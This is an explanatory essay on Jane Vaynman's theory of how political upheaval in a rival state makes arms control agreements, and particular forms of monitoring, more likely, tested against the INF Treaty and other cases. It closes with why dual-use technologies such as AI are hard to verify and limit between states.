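# Jane Vaynman's theory of arms control between adversaries and its relevance to AI

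## How can political upheaval in a rival state make an arms agreement more likely?

Jane Vaynman is a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University who studies why rival states sometimes agree to limit their weapons, and how they check on each other when they do. She first set out her theory in her Harvard doctoral dissertation, *Enemies in Agreement* (2014), and developed it into a book of the same name (2026). She was a senior adviser on arms control at the US State Department from 2022 to 2024, but notes in the book's acknowledgments that she had written its substantive parts before she went there. In separate work that extends to AI, she has studied with Andrew Coe and Tristan Volpe how inspections and dual-use technology limit what states can agree on.

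According to Vaynman's theory, an arms agreement with a rival state becomes more likely when that state gets a new leader or its people hold street protests, even if nobody abroad can tell whether the change is for the better.

### Rare agreements, uneven monitoring

Arms control includes more than the US–Soviet treaties people usually associate with the term. Vaynman uses Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 definition of arms control as any military cooperation between possible enemies that aims to make war less likely, limit the violence if war happens, and lower the cost of being prepared for it. The definition is based on an agreement's purpose, so the terms can be almost anything, such as a cap on the number of missiles, a strip of land without troops, a ban on using some weapon, or a measure against accidental war. The Treaty of Versailles, which the winners of the First World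 War imposed on Germany, and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty both count as arms control.

Vaynman studies only written agreements. If two states restrain themselves for years out of habit and mutual expectation, she would call that cooperation but not a formal agreement. The distinction matters because one of her two routes to a treaty starts from this kind of informal restraint.

By Vaynman's count, governments have made about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more common than wars between states. The first of her two puzzles is why they are so rare when an arms race is expensive for everyone in it. If two rivals each add a hundred missiles, the balance between them stays roughly the same, but both have less money and perhaps more reason to strike first in a crisis. In principle, they could have agreed on the same balance and spent less. But each would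 gain from a secret advantage, and much military development can be hidden. A government that keeps its promise while the other side arms may end up worse off than if it had raced from the start.

Vaynman assumes that mutual restraint brings real gains and asks when states are able to achieve them. Some scholars and officials would dispute that assumption. They think states seek security through superior strength or very good defences, and that treaties mostly record what powerful states already intended to do. Vaynman does not try to refute this view, so her theory has little to offer readers who doubt that the gains exist.

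Her second puzzle is why governments often settle for less than the most thorough monitoring they can get, even though secret cheating is the main obstacle to agreement. Monitoring means any way of observing whether the other side keeps an agreement, from self-reporting to on-site inspection. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union provided for on-site inspections, while other agreements ask for little more than each party's own report. Most of the time, rivals reach no agreement and keep competing. Part of the explanation is that inspectors, satellites and permanently installed sensors cost money, and an intrusive inspection can show an adversary things that the agreement does not cover.

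Vaynman treats when states sign arms agreements and what they sign as one problem, because whether a deal is worth signing depends on how much monitoring it includes. Too little monitoring lets the rival cheat unseen, while too much means the inspections themselves do damage. Either flaw can leave a government worse off than it would be with no agreement.

### From a confident belief to even odds

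Vaynman's theory starts with what one government believes about another. Suppose a rival has either strong or weak reasons to break an agreement. Other governments cannot see which, so they estimate a probability. Vaynman uses "uncertainty" to mean low confidence in that judgement, so uncertainty is greatest when the odds are 50–50. A government that sees a 90 per cent chance that its rival is a likely cheater is not uncertain in her sense, and neither is one that sees a 10 per cent chance, because both have a firm opinion.

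Growing uncertainty about a rival is bad news for a government that trusted it, but mildly good news for one that expected to be betrayed. "More uncertain" therefore doesn't necessarily mean "more worried" here, the way it tends to in ordinary speech.

Many things could weaken a state's firm opinion of its rival, but Vaynman concentrates on domestic political volatility, by which she means a significant change in the rival's political conditions that raises the possibility of a shift in its foreign policy. A new leader or a reshuffled cabinet may weigh the use of force differently, see less point in a particular weapon, or be less tempted to violate an agreement in secret. Public unrest can have a similar effect, because a government facing riots may have to choose between social spending and the army. Other states can't be sure that the rival's policy will change, but the evidence behind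 their old opinion may be out of date, and at first they have very little new evidence to replace it.

Domestic events also take effect quickly. The balance of power, each side's resources and the cost of inspections are much the same a month after a change of government as a month before, so if an agreement becomes possible in that time, a change in belief is a plausible cause. But a new leader may also want something different from the last, and the treaty may then owe more to the new policy than to uncertainty about it. Separating these two explanations is one of the harder parts of testing the theory.

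How a government responds to its new doubts about a rival depends on what it believed before. In the first case, two states expected each other to show restraint. They didn't need a treaty, because monitoring has drawbacks and neither saw much to monitor. When one of them changes leaders, the other still thinks cooperation will probably continue, but it can no longer take this for granted and wants a way to notice if cooperation stops. It therefore asks for a written agreement with modest exchanges of information, such as regular reports, a response Vaynman calls hedging.

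A state that is sure its rival would cheat sees no point in an arms treaty. After a political upheaval in the rival state, it may see some chance of benefiting from restraint. The danger of cheating is still large, so it will accept a deal only with intrusive monitoring. Vaynman calls this path "risking."

Both paths start without a formal agreement and end with one, so Vaynman expects volatility to raise the number of agreements overall. Her more distinctive prediction is that doubts about a trusted partner should lead to agreements with light monitoring, while doubts about a distrusted one should lead to heavy monitoring. These are claims about averages, so calm periods may still produce treaties and some upheavals may not.

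### Why the new leader need not look better

In Vaynman's account, the mere possibility of political change in a rival state is enough to make an arms agreement more likely. In a more common account of arms control breakthroughs, a reformer comes to power and the other side recognises him as one. Vaynman thinks this is too much to expect of observers, because good information about what a political change means is rare while the change is under way, and estimates made at the time are often poor.

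A numerical example, which is this report's and not Vaynman's, shows how the same leadership change can make some foreign officials more hopeful and others more anxious. Suppose officials know nothing about the new leader and think there is an even chance that the new leadership will affect whether the state cheats. If it does, they put the chance of cheating at 0.5. Otherwise, they keep their earlier estimate. Officials who previously put the chance at 0.9 should now lower it to 0.7, halfway between 0.9 and 0.5, and those who put it at 0.1 should raise it to 0.3. Because officials know nothing about the leader, the direction of the shift depends only on their earlier estimates.

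In one sense, the distrustful government does come to think better of its rival, because its estimate of the chance that the rival won't comply falls from 0.9 to 0.7. This can happen without any favourable evidence about the new leader, and the government may still think the leader probably won't comply. Vaynman explicitly says that after such a shift, observers still expect, on average, the same kind of rival as before.

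The argument could fail because it assumes that officials think an unknown leader is as likely to be hostile as not. Officials who believe that the rival's political system, or its position in the world, will make any leader hostile would still put the probability of hostility at 0.9 after the upheaval.

Vaynman challenges a common belief among scholars and practitioners that stability is good for cooperation, according to *Arms Control Under Uncertainty*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar she gave on her research. Most writing on international politics treats uncertainty as harmful. A government that is unsure of its neighbour's intentions builds weapons to be safe, the neighbour does the same, and both end up in an arms race that neither wanted. Other work links uncertainty to failed bargaining and war.

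Vaynman's disagreement with this tradition is narrower than it first appears. According to one well-known theory, states create international institutions to reduce uncertainty. If so, demand for institutions should rise with uncertainty, which is close to what she says about hedging. She also cites a related finding by the political scientist Scott Wolford that states are most likely to make neutrality agreements when they doubt the other side's incentives. She departs from the usual view most clearly over risking, where doubt makes possible an agreement that a state had ruled out while it was confident its rival was hostile.

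Upheaval can also make an agreement less likely, because it can make a state a poor negotiating partner. A leader whose coalition changes from month to month may not know what the legislature will ratify, and cannot promise much on behalf of a successor. *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (2019), a University of Maryland working paper, lists political and economic instability among the sources of missing information in negotiations, and warns that negotiators' responses to these gaps can harm both the talks and the resulting agreement. This warning is partly about the quality of agreements, while Vaynman's theory is about whether they happen and in what form. But the concern about unreliable partners bears directly on her prediction, and logic alone cannot show which effect is larger.

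### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration made for this reference. They are not Vaynman's model, and only their relative size matters.

A government is deciding whether to restrain its arms alongside a rival. Its payoff is 0 without a deal, 4 if it restrains its arms and the rival complies, and −6 if it restrains its arms and the rival cheats. Light monitoring subtracts 0.4 from the payoff but reduces the loss from cheating to 2.5, because the government notices the cheating sooner. Intrusive monitoring subtracts 1 and reduces the loss to 1. The rival cheats with probability p.

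An informal understanding has no monitoring, so its expected value is 4 × (1 − p) − 6 × p, or 4 − 10p. The other two formulas use the smaller loss in place of 6 and subtract the value lost to monitoring.

| Choice | Expected value | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Informal understanding | 4 − 10p | **3.0** | 1.5 | −1.0 | −5.0 |
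| Light agreement | 3.6 − 6.5p | 2.95 | **1.98** | 0.35 | −2.25 |
| Intrusive agreement | 3 − 5p | 2.5 | 1.75 | **0.5** | −1.5 |

The best choice at each level of belief is in bold. A government that sees little chance of being cheated by its rival (p = 0.1) does slightly better with an informal understanding than with any other option. If that chance rises to 0.25, it prefers a light agreement, which is hedging. A government that expects to be cheated (p = 0.9) wants no deal. If upheaval in the rival state lowers its estimate to 0.5, an intrusive agreement is worth 0.5 to it, and accepting one is risking.

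The government's best option depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to cheat. The informal understanding is best when that probability is below about 0.11, the light agreement from there to 0.4, the intrusive agreement from 0.4 to 0.6, and no deal above 0.6. At 0.55, the government thinks its rival is more likely to cheat than to comply, but an intrusive agreement is still worth 0.25. In this example, at least, the government can sign without trusting its rival.

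Governments can sign more agreements and still be worse off. The expected value of the hedging government's position falls from 3.0 to 1.98 even though it signs a treaty, because it has lost a reliable partner and the treaty recovers only part of that loss. For the government that takes a risk, the expected value rises from 0 to 0.5. This partly reconciles Vaynman with the scholars who regard uncertainty as harmful, because uncertainty between friendly states can both do harm and produce a treaty.

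The size of the shock matters as well. Under the coin-toss assumption used earlier, a 50 per cent chance that a new leader changes anything lowers a distrustful government's estimate only from 0.9 to 0.7, and with these payoffs it still refuses. The chance would have to exceed 75 per cent to make an intrusive agreement worthwhile. A trusting government would want a light agreement once the chance passed about 4 per cent. Different payoffs would change these figures, but they suggest that a minor reshuffle may be enough to make a trusting government hedge, and far too little to make a deeply distrustful one negotiate.

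In the table, the form of the agreement depends only on a government's belief after the upheaval, whereas Vaynman ties it to the belief beforehand. The two approaches lead to the same form as long as the upheaval leaves some of the old opinion in place, so that a trusting government stops short of even odds and a distrustful one does not go far past them. If order collapsed in a trusted partner, however, p could rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the form given in the table would then be intrusive inspections between former friends.

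### Vaynman's formal model

Vaynman's own model has two states, whereas the illustration describes one government making one choice. The chapter that presents the model draws on standard games from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In the book's index, Vaynman lists the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and a "Mixed Defection" version of the Prisoner's Dilemma as parts of the model.

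According to an article at E-International Relations, the Prisoner's Dilemma fits an arms race when each state most wants to be better armed than the other, least wants to be worse armed, and would rather both had fewer weapons than more. Such a state gains by cheating on a partner who complies. The Stag Hunt fits when both states prefer mutual disarmament even to arming alone. They then have no wish to cheat, but each will arm if it expects the other to. The two games match Vaynman's two kinds of rival fairly naturally, since one kind has strong reasons to cheat and the other has weak ones. The mixed game presumably pairs a state of each kind. On that reading, p in the table is the chance that the rival has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences.

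Vaynman works out separate thresholds for agreement when each side has no visibility, incomplete visibility and full visibility of what the other is doing. The table gives a rough idea of why these differ. With no visibility, the government has only the informal option, and restraint is worthwhile when p is below 0.4. If it could see everything immediately and at no cost, it could respond to a violation before suffering any loss. Restraint would then be worth 4 × (1 − p), which is above zero unless cheating is certain, so the government's opinion of its rival would hardly matter. Beliefs, and therefore political upheaval, have their effect between these extremes, where monitoring is possible but expensive and imperfect.

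Vaynman's dissertation plots the monitoring that states would ideally choose separately from the least monitoring that would still allow an agreement. The table shows the same distinction. At p = 0.5, the government prefers intrusive monitoring, worth 0.5, but would accept light monitoring, worth 0.35, over no deal. A rival that dislikes inspectors can therefore press for fewer of them. At p = 0.58, light monitoring has a negative value, so intrusive monitoring is both what the government prefers and the least it will accept.

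The one-sided example leaves out this bargaining over monitoring, which is a large omission. It also leaves out the repeated dealings between the two states that the model includes. Monitoring can deter cheating as well as reveal it, but the table holds p fixed however many inspectors there are. An agreement also needs both governments to want it. Upheaval in one state changes what the other believes, but the state in turmoil must still be willing to admit inspectors, and it may have learned nothing new about its rival.

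## Does the historical record support the theory?

Vaynman tests the theory by comparing pairs of states over a long period and by studying how officials reasoned about a few agreements. The comparison can show whether agreements tend to accompany upheaval, but only the case histories can show whether doubt about the rival was the reason. Most of the evidence on that question comes from the US–Soviet INF Treaty.

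### The Adversarial Agreements Dataset

Scholars lacked good data on agreements between adversaries, so Vaynman compiled the Adversarial Agreements Dataset from sources such as the United Nations Treaty Series. The version in her 2014 dissertation covers 1816 to 2007, and the book's version goes back to the Treaty of Utrecht of 1713.

Vaynman sorted the agreements by how much each side could learn about the other. She classed monitoring as low if states only reported on themselves or gave notice of military activities, and as high if others could observe or inspect.

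Vaynman analyzes pairs of states, so a treaty between two countries appears once in her data, and a treaty with many members appears once for every pair of members. The data also include pairs that signed nothing, which lets her test whether upheaval is more common around an agreement than at other times.

Vaynman measures upheaval using the Cross-National Time-Series archive, a long-running collection of country statistics. In her dissertation, she separates "top-down" volatility, a change of chief executive or cabinet, from "bottom-up" volatility, such as demonstrations, riots or strikes. Prior beliefs are much harder to measure because no archive records how likely each government thought the others were to cheat. In the book, she relies on votes at the United Nations to estimate them. Researchers can use a state's votes to estimate its "ideal point", or position on a scale of foreign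 policy preferences, and two states that are far apart on this scale presumably expect less cooperation from each other.

Vaynman controls for other factors that could produce an agreement: the balance of power, nuclear weapons, satellite surveillance, past agreements, military disputes and whether both states are democracies. She estimates the chance of any agreement with a logit model, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to several possible causes at once. She analyzes the type of agreement with models that have more than two outcomes. These allow for the possibility that upheaval raises the chance of a lightly monitored treaty but not of an intrusive one.

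In the dissertation, Vaynman reports that leadership change and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, even with the controls. The effect on monitoring depended on the earlier relationship between the two states, as she had predicted. Her abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, which matters because agreements are so rare. If, hypothetically, two rivals had a 1 per cent chance of signing an agreement in a calm year and upheaval doubled it, the chance would still be only 2 per cent. An effect of that size could be real and still be little help to a diplomat deciding whether to seek an agreement that year.

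Large treaties complicate the count. A treaty with 50 members produces 1,225 pairs, and a change of government in one member affects 49 of them, even if it had nothing to do with the negotiations. A measure limited to the year of signature would also miss the succession that Vaynman thinks mattered most, because Gorbachev took power 33 months before he signed the INF Treaty.

The UN votes are probably the weakest part of the evidence. They begin in 1946, so they provide no information about what governments believed about each other in the first two centuries of the catalogue. They also measure agreement on whatever the General Assembly is debating. India and Pakistan, for example, have often voted alike on decolonisation and development despite fighting several wars. Vaynman's prediction about the form of agreements depends on prior beliefs, so the measurements used to test it are less reliable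 than those for her prediction that upheaval makes agreements more common.

Even a strong correlation would not establish the mechanism, particularly for protest. Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, argued that research on arms control had overlooked protest as a possible influence on a government's own preferences. If demonstrators push their own leaders towards arms control, protests and treaties will occur together even if foreign observers never change their minds. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence of what officials thought at the time.

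Other researchers could check how far the results depend on Vaynman's coding. Uppsala University's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* includes a separate dataset on arms control agreements, which Magnus Öberg and Siri Jansson have used to map verification since the nineteenth century. Researchers could run the same test on that data to see whether the pattern holds when someone else decides what counts as an agreement.

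### The INF Treaty, 1981–1987

When American and Soviet negotiators began talks on intermediate-range missiles in Geneva in 1981, neither government expected much of the other. The Soviet Union had deployed SS-20 missiles that could reach Western Europe, and NATO planned to respond with American Pershing II and cruise missiles. Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if Moscow scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles. Many officials in Washington expected Moscow to refuse this "zero option", and it did. In 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, outlined a compromise during a walk in the woods, but their governments rejected it. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983 as the first American missiles arrived.

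Inspections were a further obstacle. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, earlier US–Soviet treaties had counted launchers because nobody could verify the number of warheads without on-site inspection, which Moscow refused. The Reagan administration then raised its standard from "adequate" to "effective" verification, which emphasized on-site inspection.

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. Within months he replaced Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister since 1957, with Eduard Shevardnadze. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons worldwide, starting with steps that included removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe. U.S. Secretary of State George Shultz came to think he was worth dealing with, while Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and Robert Gates of the CIA suspected that he wanted a pause in which to rebuild Soviet power.

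In her dissertation, Vaynman argues that the new leadership made American policymakers less certain of Soviet intentions, and that this uncertainty gave both sides room to negotiate a treaty with intrusive monitoring. But officials can disagree without being uncertain. Shultz and Weinberger could each have been sure of his own view. A president who hears two confident, opposing opinions may think them about equally likely to be right, or he may decide that one adviser is right.

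Soviet officials also tried to read American politics. In memos from late 1986, Gorbachev's senior advisers discussed Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, and the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections. Vaynman thinks Soviet leaders must have wondered whether these pressures had made Washington more serious about restraint, but she acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce. Her evidence shows that Soviet officials noticed Reagan's troubles, but not that any of them changed their estimate of whether the United States would cheat. The same troubles may also have given Reagan a reason to want a diplomatic success, in which case his wishes had changed as much as Soviet beliefs had.

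At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on sweeping nuclear cuts but disagreed over Reagan's missile defence programme. In February 1987, Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately, which left verification as one of the main issues to settle.

On 10 September 1987, senior officials came to Reagan's hotel in Miami with a list of open questions about the treaty. At the top was how much verification to demand. According to Vaynman, they were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. She relies on interviews that Howard Baker, Reagan's chief of staff, and Frank Carlucci, his national security adviser, gave to the journalist Don Oberdorfer in 1990. Their memories may have shifted in those three years, especially since the Cold War was ending, but hindsight would more likely have made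 them remember confidence than doubt. This is the best single piece of evidence for her account, because it shows the administration going ahead while the president's own advisers were still undecided about Gorbachev, two and a half years after he took power.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), it was the first treaty to allow American inspectors on Soviet soil, and Soviet inspectors gained the same access in the United States. Some inspectors continuously watched the gates of missile plants. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Stephan Kieninger describes the verification as previously unimagined.

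Vaynman's theory predicts this form of treaty between distrustful rivals. But the American demand for inspectors predated the doubts about Gorbachev. Reagan's officials had insisted on inspectors while they were still sure that the Soviets would cheat, and the larger change after 1985 was that the Soviet Union accepted them.

### Why not Andropov or Chernenko?

Three Soviet leaders died in 28 months. Yuri Andropov succeeded Leonid Brezhnev in November 1982, and Konstantin Chernenko succeeded Andropov in February 1984. Both successions were clear cases of a new leader in a distrusted state, but neither led to a treaty, and relations got worse under Andropov.

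In her book, Vaynman compares these successions with Gorbachev's. Her theory allows more than one explanation of the difference. Andropov and Chernenko both came from Brezhnev's inner circle, and Gromyko stayed at the foreign ministry under both, so American officials had good reason to expect the old policy to continue. The deeply distrustful government in the earlier worked example needed to see a better than 75 per cent chance that a new leader mattered, and few people in Washington would have put the chance that high for Chernenko. Time was also short, because both men were ill for much of their tenure and neither stayed in office half as long as Gorbachev took to reach a treaty.

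These answers are reasonable, but if a change of leader counts only when it looks big enough to matter, observers need a way to recognise such a change before they know whether a treaty followed. Otherwise, any case where no treaty followed can be explained away by saying the change was too small. Turnover below the top might serve as a test. Gorbachev replaced much of the foreign policy leadership, and this was already visible in 1985.

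### Rival explanations

Vaynman weighs several other explanations for the treaty, including the view that Moscow simply gave in to American strength. The terms were lopsided, with the Soviet Union destroying 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. But when the American missiles began arriving in 1983, the only result at first was the Soviet walkout. Pressure may take years to work, though, and the Soviet economy was in worse shape by 1987.

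Strength and doubt may also have worked together. In the worked example, a government that puts the chance of cheating at 0.9 would accept an intrusive treaty only if the gain from mutual restraint exceeded 19, rather than 4. At 0.7, the gain would have to exceed only about 5.7. Soviet concessions could therefore have appealed to Washington far more once officials became slightly less sure that the Soviets would cheat.

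Gorbachev's "new thinking" is a harder rival explanation for Vaynman's account to answer. On this view, the treaty came about because the Soviet Union had gained a leader who wanted to end the arms race. Just Security's *Arms Control After New START* argues more broadly that the big agreements came only as the Cold War was ending, thanks to an easing of ideological conflict and change inside the Soviet bloc. But that ending is easier to see in retrospect. When the treaty was signed in December 1987, Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan, and the Berlin Wall would stand for almost two more years. New thinking explains very well why Moscow accepted inspectors, but it explains less well why Washington signed. American officials could not be sure that the new thinking was real, so they wanted a treaty that would protect them if it wasn't.

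Some scholars put more weight on trust. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) treats the treaty as a case of leaders accepting vulnerability. A related idea is that Gorbachev made concessions to reassure the United States, giving up things that an aggressive state would have kept. Such signals work only if the other side believes them, a problem that *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) studies across the Cold War. If American officials had already believed Gorbachev's signals by September 1987, they would have had less reason to argue about inspections. The treaty itself may have persuaded them, but then their confidence came afterwards and cannot explain why they signed.

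Experience with arms control might also have helped. The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear weapons since 1969, and in 1986 Moscow accepted on-site inspection of military exercises under a European security agreement reached in Stockholm. The years of negotiation cannot explain the timing, because both governments already had that experience in 1983. The Stockholm agreement fits the timing better, but it also came after Gorbachev took over.

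Vaynman's theory may give too little weight to who the leader is. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) examines whether hawkish presidents find it easier than dovish ones to get arms treaties through the US Senate. In the cases it compares, Republican presidents had no trouble, while Democrats had to make concessions to win endorsements. Barack Obama, for instance, won approval of New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. Ronald Reagan's reputation as a hawk gave him an advantage that had little to do with doubts about the Soviet Union.

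The evidence supports Vaynman's account of the American side fairly well. Her account of the Soviet side is thinner, and Gorbachev's own aims explain Soviet behavior better than any uncertainty about Reagan does.

### Lahore, Egypt–Israel and Iran

None of Vaynman's other main cases pits one great power against another, so the INF Treaty has no real companion.

Vaynman presents the Lahore Declaration of 1999, a lightly monitored agreement, as an example of hedging. India and Pakistan had a modest détente in the 1990s before new leaders, Nawaz Sharif and Atal Bihari Vajpayee, came to power in 1997 and 1998. The declaration committed the two countries to measures such as advance notice of missile tests. But both had also tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which by itself was reason enough to want some rules. Within months of the declaration, they were fighting at Kargil in Kashmir.

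Vaynman's example of risking is the 1979 Egypt–Israel peace treaty, which had heavier monitoring. Egypt had food riots in January 1977, and that May Israeli voters ended decades of Labour rule by electing Menachem Begin. The treaty demilitarised parts of the border region under outside observation. But Egypt and Israel had already signed two agreements to separate their forces in the Sinai in the mid-1970s, so some of the progress toward the treaty came before the upheavals of 1977.

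Vaynman treats the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as a bargain between unequal powers, in which Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Hassan Rouhani was elected in June 2013, and an interim agreement followed in November. But American and Iranian officials had been meeting secretly in Oman before his election, and sanctions were already hurting Iran.

Iran also supplies a case in which a deal failed after political upheaval. Mass protests followed the disputed election of 2009, and that autumn negotiators worked out a deal to exchange Iranian uranium for reactor fuel. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad favoured it, but his domestic rivals attacked it, including Mir Hossein Mousavi, the candidate the protesters supported, and the deal collapsed. The upheaval may have made an agreement seem more worthwhile to foreign governments but harder for Iran's government to deliver.

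Wars show a similar pattern, but with a different explanation. *Ending the Korean War*, an article in the Belfer Center's *International Security*, attributes the end of that war to shifts in governing coalitions, which can change what a state wants as well as what it knows. Vaynman also counts the 1953 armistice as an arms control agreement. Stalin died in March of that year and the fighting stopped in July, but the timing alone doesn't show which theory the case supports.

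### Upheaval after the signing

In May 2018, three years after the Iran deal, the United States withdrew from it. Iran's leadership had not changed, but Donald Trump's arrival in the White House was the kind of event that Vaynman counts as volatility. Her theory covers states that start without a formal agreement, so the withdrawal does not contradict it. But it shows that a change of leader can end an agreement as well as start one, and a test that counts only signatures will miss the withdrawals.

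Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018), in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, use a model to show that the threat of losing office can help negotiations succeed or cause them to fail, depending on how the interests of governments and voters align. Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, add that a foreign government can influence the election through what it offers beforehand. Leaders in both models look ahead. A state that expects its partner's next government to abandon a treaty has less reason to make concessions for one now, however uncertain it is about the present government.

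Signing an agreement also doesn't guarantee that it will work. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* studies 22 cases since the First World War and tries to explain when agreements succeed by looking at features such as great-power rivalry and the kind of limits they impose. The INF Treaty did well by most standards, eliminating a whole class of missiles and lasting three decades. It ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after Russia had deployed a cruise missile that violated it. To learn whether upheaval helps arms control on balance, researchers would have to count the years that states spend under working agreements and compare the treaties that new leaders make with the ones they abandon.

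## Why is AI harder to limit than missiles or nuclear materials?

In the earlier worked example, intrusive monitoring reduced a government's payoff by 1 point. If it reduced the payoff by 4, an intrusive agreement would be worth nothing even with a rival certain to comply, so no upheaval abroad could make it attractive. Vaynman's work with Coe and Volpe explains what determines the size of this loss, and she and Volpe think it is prohibitively large for AI.

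### Too little monitoring or too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state can prove its compliance by admitting inspectors. Enough inspectors could expose any violation, and their salaries are trivial next to the cost of an arms race. But an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base.

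In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other monitors it, detecting an attempt with probability τ. Let L be the lowest value of τ that deters cheating, and H the highest that the monitored state can safely allow. If spies and satellites alone cannot reach L, the two states can make a deal with inspections if and only if L ≤ H. Suppose deterrence requires a 60 per cent chance of detection, but inspections endanger the monitored state above 40 per cent. Then no level of monitoring works, even though both states would gain from a deal.

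In slightly simplified notation, L is the smallest τ for which

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret programme costs k per period and succeeds with probability λ, and success leaves the cheater better off by G than punishment would. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. The deal saves S by avoiding arms spending and conflict, and the cheater loses its share of S if the programme succeeds and becomes known, or if it fails and the monitors notice. The factor δ discounts the next period.

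H is the largest τ for which

1 + δA(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

A(τ) is what the monitoring state could get by attacking or racing with the knowledge its inspectors have gathered. The other terms on the left are what the monitored state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. N is its payoff from conflict once armed, and C is its payoff if the attempt to arm fails. The right-hand side is everything the two states have to divide, now and in the future. If their alternatives to the deal add up to more than that, no division will keep both states in it. More intrusive inspections raise A(τ) until the condition fails.

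Coe and Vaynman prove that, in their model, some deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only compliance, however strong the temptation to cheat. Distrust alone therefore cannot prevent an agreement. This fits a little awkwardly with Vaynman's theory of upheaval, in which beliefs about the rival matter most. The model and the theory are compatible if beliefs determine how much monitoring a government wants and the trade-off determines how much it can get.

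Iraq is their most striking case. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the Special Security Office, which concealed his weapons programmes but also protected him personally. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him at the time. He had suspended the programmes by 1996, but officials in Washington took his obstruction as a sign of guilt. In the early 1930s, Britain wanted to keep inspectors from seeing how little war material it had. The great powers did limit large warships between the wars, because spies could see a battleship under construction years before it was finished.

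### Better sensors, better spies

Better surveillance should help arms control by letting states check compliance from outside, without inspectors, but Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that the same information can give the observer a military advantage. She asks how a technology affects what states can monitor unaided and what they can conceal, and whether it allows "demonstrable control" over the information collected. AI is one of her four examples, along with small satellites, drones and digital manufacturing.

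Demonstrable control means that the inspected state can check what the other side has learned, instead of relying on its promise to ignore the rest. A simple example from the INF negotiations was a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the details of permitted ones. AI makes such control harder because it can draw new conclusions from data that seemed harmless when a state handed it over. For example, routine reports on computer use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). A government would also have to worry about what a future system might infer from the stored reports.

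### Twenty-four weapon technologies

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe asked why states had managed to limit some technologies with civilian uses but not others. They rated 24 weapon technologies on two qualities.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judged it by the technology's physical features, how developers build it, where and how users deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. Low distinguishability creates a detection problem, because a violation can look like ordinary civilian activity. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which they judged by its range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. High integration creates a disclosure problem, because an inspector checking one thing also sees many others.

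| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections |
| **High integration** | Aircraft and ships: treaties relying on intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space systems since 1970: no agreements |

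Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination the "dead zone". Nuclear technology falls outside it because inspectors in a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, even though the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they raised no security concerns beyond the nuclear programme.

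A technology can also become easier or harder to limit over time. In 1962, American intelligence could locate Soviet rocket sites but struggled to tell missiles from space launchers because both used the same boosters and launch facilities. By 1971, missiles were in underground silos and space rockets had become larger and visibly different. Vaynman and Volpe credit this change for much of the success of the 1970s missile talks, whereas Coe and Vaynman had emphasised better satellites. Space technology, however, became harder to limit. The superpowers agreed in 1967 not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, but three later rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

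Some of the 24 technologies changed category, so there are 29 cases in total. Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23, moderate support in one, and neither support nor contradiction in five. This is impressive, but they sorted the technologies and graded the results themselves, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. The main exception in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which states signed without any verification provisions.

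Some of Vaynman and Volpe's classifications are open to question. They give modern biological and chemical technology the same ratings, with few military uses, many civilian ones, and difficulty telling the two apart. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it, and chemical weapons are subject to a treaty with intrusive inspections. They also rate military and civilian aircraft as easy to tell apart from 1903 onwards, although Coe and Vaynman had attributed the failure of interwar limits on air forces partly to the difficulty of doing so. The two qualities clearly matter, but they don't determine whether a treaty is possible.

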